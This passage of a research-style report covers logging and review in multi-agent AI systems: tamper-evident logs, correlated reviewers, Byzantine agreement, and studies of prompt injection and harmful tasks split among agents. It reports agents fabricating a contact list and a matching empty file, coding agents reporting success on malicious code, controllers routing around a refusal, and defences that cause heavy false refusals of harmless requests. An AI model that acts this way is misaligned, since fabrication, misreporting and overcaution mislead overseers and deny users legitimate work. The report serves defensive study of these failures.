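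| Decision and reason | Pay; invoice reader reports a bill for $500.00 | Pay; account number valid, balance sufficient | Accept; signature valid |
| Action | Sends "Pay 500.00 to account 4471" | Orders a transfer of $50,000 | Transfers $50,000 |
| Effect | Message delivered | Bank returns a reference number | Balance falls by $50,000 |

A reviewer can see the error here because entries 1 and 2 quote both messages. The error would not be visible in a log that described each message as "payment of invoice 2093". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out a similar gap in a draft internet standard for agents. The standard's seven minimum log fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient.

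In the other three histories, the amount in both messages would be $50,000. A reviewer could find a mistaken quotation only by checking the document behind the controller's reason, and a planted sentence only if the log includes what each agent read. If the finance manager were stealing the money, every field would be consistent, but the log would at least identify the manager at the start of the chain.

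When a language model writes the reason for a decision, that reason is the least reliable field in the log entry. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. It also cautions that a model's written reasoning does not always match the strategy it acts on. The log should therefore keep the model's explanation separate from the result of any rule that ordinary code applied. If the entry includes the rule's version, as Infosecurity Magazine recommends, an auditor can rerun the rule and check whether the result is the same.

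Logs should also record refusals. If the payment agent declines four versions of an instruction and accepts a fifth, a log without the refusals shows only one normal payment. The format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* separates tasks that an agent rejected from tasks that failed, which a system needs to know before it retries anything, but it provides only an optional error code for the reason. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log even the plans that an agent considered and rejected. It makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for keeping the records coherent across agents. That operator has to make sure that the controller cannot edit them.

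### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Cryptography can make changes to a log detectable, though it cannot stop someone who controls the computer from making them. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint, and for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

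A hash chain links each entry's fingerprint to everything before it. Call the three entries in the table X₁, X₂ and X₃, let H be the hash function, and let ‖ mean joining two pieces of text. Starting from a fixed value C₀, the logging program computes

C₁ = H(C₀ ‖ X₁)
C₂ = H(C₁ ‖ X₂)
C₃ = H(C₂ ‖ X₃)

Suppose someone later changes "50000" to "500" in entry 2 to hide the overpayment. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets the same C₁ but a different C₂, so the check fails at entry 2. C₃ changes too, because it is computed from C₂.

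However, an intruder who controls the whole log can recompute C₂ and C₃ after making the change, so that the new chain is consistent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that logs agents' permissions and tool calls in such a chain, acknowledges that only an outside copy of the latest fingerprint can reveal a complete rewrite. It lets operators store that fingerprint separately, where nobody can overwrite it. If an outside auditor has the original C₃, the rewritten chain will not match it.

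Schneier and Kelsey found a way to protect old log entries even when the logging machine is offline. They described it in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* and in a journal article, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A₁. The logging machine uses A₁ to compute an authentication code for entry 1, which only someone with that key could produce. It then hashes A₁ to get A₂ and permanently deletes A₁. It repeats these steps for entries 2 and 3, using the newest key each time.

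An intruder who seizes the machine after entry 3 finds only A₄. To alter entry 2 without detection, the intruder would need A₂, which they cannot compute from A₄ because the hash function cannot be reversed. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can compute every later key and find any code that does not match. The intruder can delete earlier entries but cannot forge replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the gap when it receives the log. After the takeover, however, the intruder can write any new entries.

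To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor needs every link between that entry and a fingerprint they already trust. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate that this takes an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes, in a log of 80 million entries. Their design, which builds on an older structure called a Merkle tree, needs about 3 kilobytes for the same check.

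A Merkle tree combines fingerprints in pairs. In simplified form, the logger hashes each entry separately to get h₁, h₂ and h₃. It joins h₁ and h₂ and hashes the result to get h₁₂. There is no fourth entry yet, so the logger joins h₃ to an empty slot and hashes the result to get h₃₀. Finally, it computes the root, R = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₀), signs it and sends it to the auditor.

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the logger sends the entry with h₁ and h₃₀. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with h₁ to get h₁₂, combines that with h₃₀, and compares the answer with R. If somebody has changed "50000" to "500", then h₂, h₁₂ and the root all change. The auditor doesn't need to read entries 1 or 3. Proofs stay small as the log grows because doubling its length adds only one level to the tree.

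A fourth entry fills the empty slot and produces a new root. The logger can send the auditor h₁₂, h₃ and h₄ to prove that it only added to the log. The auditor computes the old root from h₁₂, h₃ and the empty slot, and the new root from all three values. If both match the roots the logger signed, the first three entries have not changed.

This protection depends on somebody checking the log, because, as Crosby and Wallach observe, a logger can tamper freely with any entries it knows nobody will audit. Random checks are very likely to expose repeated tampering. Auditors also need to compare the roots they receive, or a dishonest logger could show each of them a different history.

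The tree also supports searches. The logger can label every branch with the largest payment beneath it and include the labels in the hashes. When an auditor asks for all payments above $10,000, the logger returns them with the labels of the branches it left out. The auditor can confirm that none of those branches contains a payment above $10,000, so the logger cannot omit the $50,000 payment without the auditor noticing. It could still omit a large payment that somebody had wrongly entered as $500.

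### An unaltered record can still be false

If the payment agent had falsely written "paid $500" in the first place, the hash chain would protect that entry just as well as a true one. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client "could insert garbage" into their log, and promise only that nobody can later hide or change an entry unnoticed. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey warns that logs like his own work only if the logging machine "is honest when the logs are written". Digital signatures have the same limit. Reid and colleagues note that when organisations sign records of their own agents' actions, each signature commits the signer to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the action took place.

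Missing entries are harder to notice than false ones. If an agent sends money without logging it, the entry numbers have no gap, because the log assigns a number only when an entry arrives.

One remedy is to keep the log where the agent can't reach it. Where a reliable connection exists, Schneier and Kelsey considered it better to send each entry to a trusted computer as soon as it is created than to rely on their changing keys. They designed those keys for devices that are often offline, such as electronic wallets, but a payment agent has to be online to reach the bank. Sending entries to another computer still protects only what the agent writes, so it is better for a gateway that every payment must pass through to write the log from what it observes.

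*Bounded Agents* (2026) requires the infrastructure around an agent to store a record of each action before the action can run, and concludes that the log is therefore complete. This holds only for actions that go through that infrastructure. An agent with another route to a bank, for example, could transfer money without the transfer appearing in the log. A record stored before the action also cannot include its effect. The bank might reject the transfer, or a fault might send it twice, so the log needs another entry from the bank afterwards.

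The other remedy is to compare records that different parties wrote. Zhao gives an invented example of a company that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent keeps a log, an authorization server records the permissions people grant, and the mail gateway records what it delivers. For one email, all three records match on the recipient, the attachment and the order of events. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, and the gateway's record shows that the email went out, but the authorization server has no permission for it. This one email contradicts the claim, provided the authorization server's log is complete for the period.

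Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that an agent followed a rule. The claim is contradicted if one action clearly broke the rule. It is supported only if independent evidence shows that the log captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to identify the missing record. The standard for support is rightly demanding, because a log can show no violations either because the agent complied or because it stopped recording its actions.

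Reviewers can compare the payment agent's log with the bank statement. They need to check every entry in both, because checking only the log entries would find payments the agent recorded but did not make, and miss payments it made but did not record. They will still miss money that left through an account they did not think to include.

Even complete and accurate logs may not be enough to determine what went wrong. Reid and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the log contains the decisive step, but that step is hard to find. In the second, there is no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions, so an investigator can only attribute the harm to the group of agents together.

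### Reviewing before or after the action

A reviewer who checks each payment before it goes out can prevent a loss, but this delays every payment, good or bad. If the review happens the next day instead, it causes no delay, but the reviewer can only report a bad payment and try to recover the money.

Suppose one in 1,000 payments to new accounts is bad, each bad payment costs the bank $50,000, and the reviewer catches 90% of them. Reviewing payments before they go out saves an average of $45 per payment (0.001 × 0.9 × $50,000). Reviewing them a day later saves $22.50 if the bank can still recover half of the money. The reviewer's time costs the same either way, so holding a payment is worthwhile when the delay costs less than the $22.50 difference. The case for reviewing first is much stronger for an action that nobody can undo, such as publishing confidential files, because later review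 recovers nothing, and there is little reason to do it for a draft that nobody has sent yet.

An approval given in advance is useful only if the agent does what the reviewer approved. In Zhao's example, the company's policy requires each permission to name the recipient and include a hash of the attachment, so an agent cannot get approval for one document and send another. An approval may also go out of date, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a purchasing agent checks its $20,000 limit only once, before a negotiation lasting several days. Its owner then lowers the limit to $10,000, but the agent closes the deal above that amount. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) sets a rule that every hand-over must retain the latest decision, its scope, and evidence of the effects that somebody can observe independently.

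Besides being faster, reviewing afterwards lets the reviewer see results and patterns, such as a run of $9,000 payments to one supplier or an agent's selective refusals.

Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period as a compromise for transactions between companies, during which either side's owner can still cancel an agreed deal. The bookkeeping system could do something similar by scheduling payments to new accounts for the following morning. A reviewer would then have the night to compare each payment with its bill, and most suppliers would not notice the delay.

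### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad operations and their errors are independent, 1% of bad operations will get past both (10% × 10%). Their errors are often not independent, because the cases that fool one reviewer tend to fool the other.

Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 when the reviewers always miss the same things. For two reviewers with the same miss rate, the chance that both miss is

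p² + ρp(1 − p).

The added term is the covariance of the two errors, and p(1 − p) is the variance of each error. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss a bad operation is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Out of 1,000 bad operations, a single reviewer misses 100, two independent reviewers both miss 10, and two correlated reviewers both miss 55. The second reviewer therefore catches only 45% of what the first missed, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

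A company can therefore do better with a weaker reviewer whose errors are unrelated. One that misses 20% of bad operations by itself brings the joint miss rate down to 2% (0.1 × 0.2). It could miss 55% and still match the correlated reviewer.

Adding more copies of the same reviewer may barely help. Suppose a model cannot recognise about 5.3% of bad operations, and each copy independently misses 5% of the rest. One copy then misses 10% of all bad operations, and two together miss 5.5%. A third copy lowers the rate to about 5.3%, and it stays there however many more are added. An attacker who finds out which operations the model cannot recognise will use those, and the actual miss rate will then be much higher than the average.

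Real errors may follow a different pattern from this, but Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models which found that models do share mistakes. Adding reviewers also increases false refusals if any one of them can halt a payment. Two independent reviewers who each wrongly flag 2% of good payments will together hold up nearly 4%.

### Agreement among agents that may be lying

Reviewers can also be compromised, and a compromised reviewer may give different accounts to different colleagues. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) models this with generals surrounding an enemy city who communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent.

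"The Byzantine Generals Problem" proves that loyal generals can't be guaranteed to agree using unsigned messages unless more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal, so coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. Suppose there are three agents. The controller tells the payment agent to pay, but a reviewing agent reports that the controller ordered it not to pay. Either the controller sent conflicting orders or the reviewer is lying, and the payment agent can't tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases.

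The problem can be solved with four agents, including the controller, if only one is a traitor. The controller sends its order to the other three, each of them tells the other two what it received, and each follows the majority. If one of the three lies about an honest controller's order, the other two still have two true copies each. If the controller is the traitor and sends three different orders, the three honest agents all end up with the same three values, so they act alike when they apply the same rule.

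Signatures that nobody can forge remove the two-thirds requirement. The payment agent can show the reviewer the controller's signed order, and a controller that signs two conflicting orders can be caught by comparing them. Signing messages takes software little computation, so systems of agents should do it.

The theorem guarantees that the honest agents will agree, but not that their decision will be a good one. If a hijacked controller sends every agent the same order to pay $50,000, both conditions are satisfied and the honest agents will all agree to pay. When reviewers vote on whether a bill is genuine, a few traitors can swing the result only if the others are nearly evenly split. However, the vote is a useful check only if the honest majority can recognise a forged bill.

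Using copies of one model as reviewers makes it less safe to assume that the number of traitors stays below a known limit. Ten reviewers can tolerate three traitors. If each reviewer fails 10% of the time independently, four or more will fail together in about 1.3% of cases. If they are copies that all fail on the same planted sentence, all ten will fail together in 10% of cases. Lamport and colleagues also require a loyal general to follow the procedure exactly, including passing on the order it received. A language model may paraphrase the order, or change its answer because the others disagree. Ordinary code should therefore relay the signed messages and count the votes, and Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the agents' first answers from one another.

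### What makes a reviewer independent

Giving reviewers different information helps most with honest mistakes. For example, a reviewer with its own copy of the bill can catch the dropped decimal point. But the bill could also contain text planted to mislead that reviewer, so the company can add a second reviewer that sees only the supplier list and past payments.

Different models have at least partly different blind spots. Reid and colleagues advise companies to find out which of their agents share a base model, training data or a style of prompt. They also describe a case where using models from different companies was not enough, because the agents trusted the same shared folder. In a public experiment called the AI Village in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. When o3 asked for the list, a Claude model from Anthropic created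 an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days looking for it while people repeatedly told them it was not real.

Incentives affect both people and models. An accounts clerk whose bonus depends on paying bills quickly has a reason not to check them closely. Similarly, if developers reward an agent for good marks from a reviewing model, they may train it to exploit that reviewer's weaknesses. Reid and colleagues would keep the reviewers' scores out of the agents' training.

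A separate line of command means nobody under review can instruct, replace or switch off the reviewer, or decide which records it receives. Of the four conditions, only this one offers much protection against the dishonest finance manager. Zhao's example meets it only partly. The three logs are good evidence against a misbehaving agent because different systems write them. But departments of the same company export all three, and no outsider has a fingerprint of the agent's log, so management could still withhold or change records. Crosby and Wallach imagine accounting firms running systems that audit their clients' log servers, which would let an outsider keep its own copy of each root and choose what to check.

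### Privacy, storage and attention

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a complete log of agents' work as a high-value target, containing whole tasks, intermediate reasoning, personal data and the contents of access credentials. The log should never include credentials that still work. To protect the other contents, Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each entry with its own key, so that a reviewer can read some types of entry and verify the others without being able to read them.

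*aiAuthZ* describes how to delete personal data without breaking the hash chain. It computes the chain from the decisions and fingerprints of the sensitive content, and stores the content itself separately, encrypted. The company can later erase the content and still prove that a particular decision occurred. But an auditor who arrives after the content is erased cannot read the bill, so the company has to keep the content at least as long as this kind of fraud usually takes to surface.

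Storage is a smaller problem than it may seem. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core. When other hardware computed the signatures, it handled 10,500, or 1.1 terabytes of logs a week. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recording and searching the links between information and the actions it influenced takes the most resources. An investigator needs these links to trace a payment to a planted sentence. Infosecurity Magazine suggests matching the level of detail to the risk, with much less detail for an agent that summarises public documents than for one that moves money.

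Human reviewers have limited attention, and false alarms can use it up. Suppose an automatic reviewer checks 10,000 payments, of which ten are bad. If it catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, it flags nine bad payments and about 200 good ones. A person checking the flagged payments will find that about 22 of every 23 are fine, and may start approving them without looking. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds it.

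They also recommend planting known errors among the real cases to measure how many the reviewers catch. If the accounts staff catch nine out of ten false invoices when they have plenty of time but only six out of ten on a busy Friday, any calculation should use the Friday miss rate of 40%.

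## Experiments on malicious and hijacked instructions

Researchers have tested agents in simulated workplaces, where they can send a bad instruction hundreds of times and count the refusals. The results depend partly on what they count as a refusal. If the payment agent answers a dishonest order by writing that it has no access to the bank, no money moves, but the agent might have paid if it could. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts such a reply as a non-refusal unless the agent also objects to the request itself.

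*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) sorts a subordinate agent's responses into refusal, partial execution and full execution. It judges each response against the original harmful task, not the wording of the delegated instruction. A subordinate that completes a harmful task is therefore scored as fully executing it, even if the controller reworded the task to sound innocent. This standard measures how much the subordinate protects the system, but it can't show whether the subordinate could have known the task was harmful.

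### Why one agent's refusal did not stop a hijacked system

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked systems built with three open-source toolkits, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. An honest user asked the system to look at a web page or file. An attacker had written it to make the system run a program that would give an outsider control of the user's computer. The planted text resembled a routine error report. The agent that read it passed it on, and the controller treated it as a progress update on the job.

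The table gives the share of trials in which systems using OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the attacker's program. Each figure in the first column comes from 60 trials covering two wordings of the user's request and three versions of the false report.

| How the system chose the next agent | Web page led to a downloaded file | File was already on the computer | Everything was on one web page |
|---|---|---|---|
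| AutoGen, controller with a task ledger | 58% | 97% | 27% |
| AutoGen, controller without a ledger | 65% | 95% | 37% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 87% | 30% |
| CrewAI, default controller | 62% | 68% | not tested |
| MetaGPT, data interpreter | 90% | 8% | not tested |

MetaGPT was the most vulnerable system in the first column and the least vulnerable in the second, so no single rate describes how exposed a system is. The paper's averages across models, which range from 45% to 64% for the downloaded file, are also hard to reconcile with its per-model figures. It reports an average of 58% for AutoGen's fixed order, but the four models it lists average about 77%.

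When a user openly asked for the same act, running malicious code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the requests and carried out none. Its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, refused 86% and carried out 6%. Older prompt injections, which planted an order in the material, succeeded in at most 1% of trials. These two models were therefore vulnerable mainly because of how the system passed information between agents. The experiment shows less about Google's two Gemini 1.5 models, which never refused the direct request either.

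Triedman and colleagues describe several runs in which an agent refused or at least noticed the danger. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the controller, which ordered it to run the code. In another run, the controller reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It practised on a dummy file, noticed that this was not the file the user wanted, and ended up running the attacker's file.

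In each of these runs, an agent objected to one step, but the task stayed open and the controller kept looking for another way to satisfy the user. The runs show how a refusal can fail, though Triedman and colleagues don't count how often this happened. The runs do support applying a refusal to the whole task. A rule like the one Trail of Bits proposes, that nothing read from the web may lead to the agent that runs code, would have stopped the attack regardless of the controller's judgment. It would also have stopped a user who wanted the system to download and run a legitimate program.

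A more capable controller model did not make the system safer. In CrewAI, the researchers combined GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in different roles and tested an attack that stole personal data. With GPT-4o as the subordinate agent, the attack through a local file succeeded in 37% of trials under a GPT-4o controller and in 23% under GPT-4o-mini. The researchers attribute the difference to a more capable controller's ability to complete long sequences of steps more reliably, including the attacker's.

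All four models date from 2024. Newer ones may resist much better, as GPT-5.5 did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, but controllers still tend to trust what their subordinates report. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (September 2026) found that controllers adopted a subordinate agent's unsafe claim in 63.8% of cases without an independent check and 34.9% with one. Controllers that adopted the claim took the dangerous action in 42.6% of cases, compared with 12.2% for those that did not.

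If the check left those last two rates unchanged, it would lower the share of tasks with a dangerous action from about 32% to 23%. This improvement is smaller than the fall in adoption because some controllers act dangerously without believing the claim. The harmful change remained in 96.1% of cases where the action was completed, which is a good reason to put the check before the action.

### Dividing a harmful task among specialists

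The user in those experiments was a victim. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) instead tested a malicious user, with every agent working as its developer intended. They took harmful web-browsing, coding and desktop-computer tasks that other researchers had written for single agents, and gave the same tasks to groups of agents organised in different ways.

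The researchers mainly used GPT-4o and ran some of the tests on five other models. In the "star" arrangement, a controller gives work to specialists who do not communicate with one another. In a "chain", agents pass the work on in a fixed order, and in a "mesh", they hand tasks to one another without a controller. The table shows how often the agents completed the harmful task in each arrangement.

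| Arrangement (GPT-4o) | Browser, 100 tasks | Code, 160 tasks | Desktop, 44 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Controller and one general agent | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star, three specialists | 27.0% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

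In the browser experiments, the rate of harmful completions rose sharply only when the researchers divided the browser's functions among specialists. With four specialists, one agent could open pages, another could fill in forms, and the other two could scroll and click. The number of agents does not explain the results, because adding a controller and one general agent halved the rate. The controller refused 94% of the tasks while planning, whereas an agent working alone refused 75%.

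Hagag and colleagues recorded the stage at which each refusal occurred, so their results also show how much protection the subordinate agents gave. In the browser tests with four specialists, the controller let 55 of the 100 harmful tasks through, and the specialists refused only two of those. An agent whose only job is to click a button sees little sign of harm. In the code tests, the controller let about 74% of the tasks through, and the specialists refused 43% of those. A request to write code reveals more of its purpose than a request to click a button.

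Subordinate agents can therefore provide a second barrier by refusing when the delegated instruction still contains enough of the original task. The payment agent probably falls between these cases. It sees more than the clicking agent does, since it has the recipient and the sum, but it doesn't see the plan behind the payment.

The effect of how the agents were connected also depended on the task. In the browser tests, the mesh was the safest of the three ways to connect four specialists, possibly because each agent could see the full goal and refuse it. But it completed the fewest harmless tasks, 81.0%, compared with 97.6% for the star. In the code tests, the chain was the most dangerous. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code in that order. They refused only 8.1% of tasks at the planning stage, and the review stage evidently gave little protection. Hagag and colleagues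 suggest that the familiar order made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

Shared memory lets every agent see the history of actions, observations and reasoning, but it didn't consistently reduce harmful completions. In the browser tests with a star topology, harmful completions barely changed, going from 31% to 33%, and the specialists still refused only 2% of all tasks. In the code tests, shared memory raised harmful completions from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star and lowered them from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. The extra information can reveal a harmful plan, but it can also help the agents carry one out, so giving a subordinate agent more context doesn't guarantee that it will object.

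Specialisation did not make the systems worse at harmless tasks, at least in the browser. Groups of specialists completed 95% to 98% of these tasks, and the single agent completed 92.9%. There were only 42 tasks, so the gap amounts to one or two tasks, which is too small to call the specialists better. A developer who tested only performance would have seen no sign of the problem.

Results varied widely among the other models. With two specialists, the rate of harmful completions in the browser rose from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The rate never exceeded 7% for Claude Sonnet 4 or 3% for GPT-5.4, the newest of the six models. GPT-5.4 also completed none of the harmful coding tasks under a controller, regardless of the number of specialists.

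GPT-5.4 looks less safe when unfinished tasks are counted. Working alone in the browser, it took at least one harmful action in 3% of tasks. When a controller wrote a detailed plan and gave it to a single executing agent, that figure rose to 28%, although the pair completed only 3% of the tasks. An unfinished harmful task can still do damage, especially if one of its steps sends a message or deletes a file. On the desktop, GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% of harmful tasks alone and 15.9% with a controller and one executing agent, but the difference is only two tasks out of 44.

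The smaller differences in this study deserve caution because language models graded most of the outcomes. When the researchers checked a tenth of the remaining records by hand, they disagreed with 7% of the grades and corrected the errors they found. The jump from 10% to 38% in the browser is much too large to be explained by grading errors of that size. The study also didn't test prompt injection or include a separate monitoring agent, so it can't show how well the same arrangements would work with a reviewer.

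### Orders from an agent and orders from a person

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) provides the most direct comparison of how agents respond to the same order from a controller and from a human user. It gave models a malicious command from a person, from a retrieved document and from another agent. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all current in mid-2025. Every model ran the command when another agent sent it, including models that had resisted the identical command from a person. The calling agent passed the command on without using persuasion.

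The published results for this attack cover one kind of command and give only a yes or no for each model, so they don't show how often each model would comply. Still, a model's record of refusing users is a poor guide to whether it will refuse a controller.

Experiments in 2026 varied the authority behind an order more than the type of sender. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether agents followed rules that carried fines of different sizes. GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 obeyed almost every time, whether the rule used "must" or a weaker verb, while Grok and DeepSeek obeyed much less when the wording was weaker. Compliance collapsed in every model when the agents had a manager's authorization or a cost policy from the company's board.

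This is a serious problem for a payment agent, because both a dishonest finance manager and a hijacked controller can supply an authorization. Stricter wording of the spending rule would not help much if one sentence from a superior cancels it, but a permissions table outside the model would still apply.

Authorization can also be a good reason to proceed. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had the harmless job of checking a server's free disk space. Their access details worked, but on connecting they saw a notice telling automated agents to stay out. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, all stopped every time. The researchers then added a standing instruction that the server's owner had authorized the check. With that instruction, GPT-4o stopped in only 20% of trials, while the other two still stopped in all trials.

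It isn't obvious which agents behaved better. If the owner had given permission, the two cautious agents refused legitimate work, but if the claim of permission was false, GPT-4o disregarded a warning because of an unverified sentence. The agents could not check whether the claim was true, so the test measures how much weight each gives to a claim of authority. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini responded in opposite ways, although they come from the same developer and the same year. A company that replaced one with the other to save money would therefore also change when its agent stops.

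### The cost of making agents suspicious

Developers could try to fix these failures by telling agents to be more careful. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both what this prevents and its drawbacks. The study simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a project manager called Atlas and a robot technician called Deng. After the agents had begun an ordinary research task, an attacker sent one of them an instruction meant to cause an explosion. The instruction could then spread, because agents reword requests and pass them to their colleagues.

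The researchers compared four defences. In the first, a "passive" safety instruction, they told every agent to watch for suspicious messages. In the second, an "active" instruction, they also told the agents to warn one another. In the other two, which they call vaccines, they planted a false memory in each agent. The passive vaccine was a memory of receiving a dangerous order, such as to flood the laboratory to test its drains, and ignoring it. The active vaccine was a memory of receiving an order to send the microscopes to an outside address and alerting a colleague. None of the instructions or memories mentioned explosions.

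For each model and defence, the researchers ran 36 simulations with 12 malicious messages and counted the runs without an explosion. To measure false refusals, they took 30 agents from ordinary simulations, gave each one six odd but harmless instructions, and recorded how often it complied. The table gives the averages for five OpenAI models released in 2024, then the results for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

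| Defence | No explosion, average | Accepted harmless instructions, average | No explosion, GPT-4o (August) | Accepted harmless instructions, GPT-4o (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% | 100% | 26.1% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% | 94.4% | 92.2% |

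With an active instruction, the August version of GPT-4o had a perfect record of preventing explosions, but it also turned down about five out of six harmless requests. Under the halting rule, whether this is a good trade depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each one does, and in most offices it would be a very bad one.

The planted memories gave about as much protection with almost no increase in false refusals. Active memories did best on average, although their lead of about two points over the active instruction is too small to mean much with 180 runs per defence. The difference in accepted instructions, 87.6% against 60.7%, is large. A likely reason is that a general warning doesn't define "suspicious", and many models treat anything unusual as suspicious. A remembered case gives the agent an example of a dangerous order, and most odd requests don't resemble it.

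The defences worked better for some models than for others. Passive memories made no difference for GPT-4o-mini, with explosions still occurring in half the runs, while active memories raised its share of safe runs to 86.1%. Both instructions seemed to make GPT-3.5 less safe, lowering its share of safe runs from 86.1% to 72.2% and 66.7%. With 36 runs in each condition, chance may account for part of that fall, but a developer would still want to test a defence on the model it will protect.

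Planted memories also create a small problem for auditors. The agent's transcript opens with an attack that never took place, and the agent may mention it when explaining a decision. The log should label the memory as artificial so that investigators don't spend time looking into the attack.

Peigné and colleagues point out that an agent's willingness to accept odd requests is only a proxy for how well it works with others. An agent that checks an unusual request with a colleague might be slower but more useful. They also used simple attacks and tested only one workplace. The need to report both resistance to attacks and acceptance of unusual requests should still apply elsewhere, because a defence can resist more attacks by refusing more requests of every kind.

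### Jailbreak tests and rules for using tools

Companies choosing a model for the payment agent may look at how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer prohibits, such as bomb-making instructions. The payment agent needs to follow a different kind of rule, because sending money to a new account is not wrong in itself and only the company's policy forbids it.

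*ASTRA* (Hazan, Mathov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow local rules while using tools. The researchers, from the software company Intuit, built ten simulated agents, including a travel agent, a printer manager, a sales data assistant and a delivery drone. Each had its own tools and rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company or on extending a robot arm beyond two metres. The researchers made 14 illegitimate requests to each agent. Some claimed to come from an administrator, some invented an emergency, and about a third used no trick. Some tools also returned text containing planted instructions.

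The tests covered 13 open models with one to eight billion parameters, small by current standards. The best, cogito:8b, blocked 89% of the attacks and the worst, hermes3:3b, blocked 24%. Size did not predict the result well. With two billion parameters, granite3.3:2b blocked 88%, while llama3.1:8b, with eight billion, blocked 54%.

Resistance to ordinary jailbreaks did not predict resistance to attacks on tool rules either. Llama3.2:3b blocked 98% of the jailbreaks but only 40% of the attacks on its tool rules. Across the 13 models, Hazan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.38 between the two scores and suggested that the two abilities might conflict.

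Their data do not really support that suggestion. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.38 could easily be chance. It also depends entirely on three models from Meta's Llama family, which all resisted jailbreaks very well but followed their tool rules poorly. Among the other ten, the correlation is about +0.65. The Llama models show that a developer can train a model to be very good at one and poor at the other, which is enough reason to test the two separately.

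ASTRA provides very little evidence about false refusals. It has 140 illegitimate requests and only ten legitimate ones, one for each agent, and its main score is the percentage of attacks blocked. A model that refused every request would score 100%. Given the results from the chemistry laboratory, choosing a model on that score alone would be unwise.

### Broken instructions

These experiments have focused much more on malicious instructions than on malformed ones. ASTRA comes closest to testing malformed instructions. Hazan and colleagues recorded a violation when an agent called a nonexistent tool or gave a tool the wrong parameters, and they deliberately left some tool documentation incomplete. But they combined these errors with other violations in a single score, and many of the requests behind them were hostile.

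ToolEmu, an earlier benchmark, tests harm from vague instructions. In one example, a user asks about an account balance and the agent misunderstands and transfers money. The bookkeeping system needs to prevent honest failures like this one, although here the vague instruction comes directly from a person instead of through a controller.

The four main studies don't measure how often a subordinate agent halts when its controller's message is garbled or contradicts itself. A test could start from ordinary delegated instructions and damage some of them in known ways, for example by deleting the account number, giving two different due dates or moving a decimal point. It would compare how often the agent stopped on the damaged and undamaged versions. The agent should catch the missing number and the conflicting dates. The moved decimal point would be a fair test only if the agent also had the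 original bill or a checksum.

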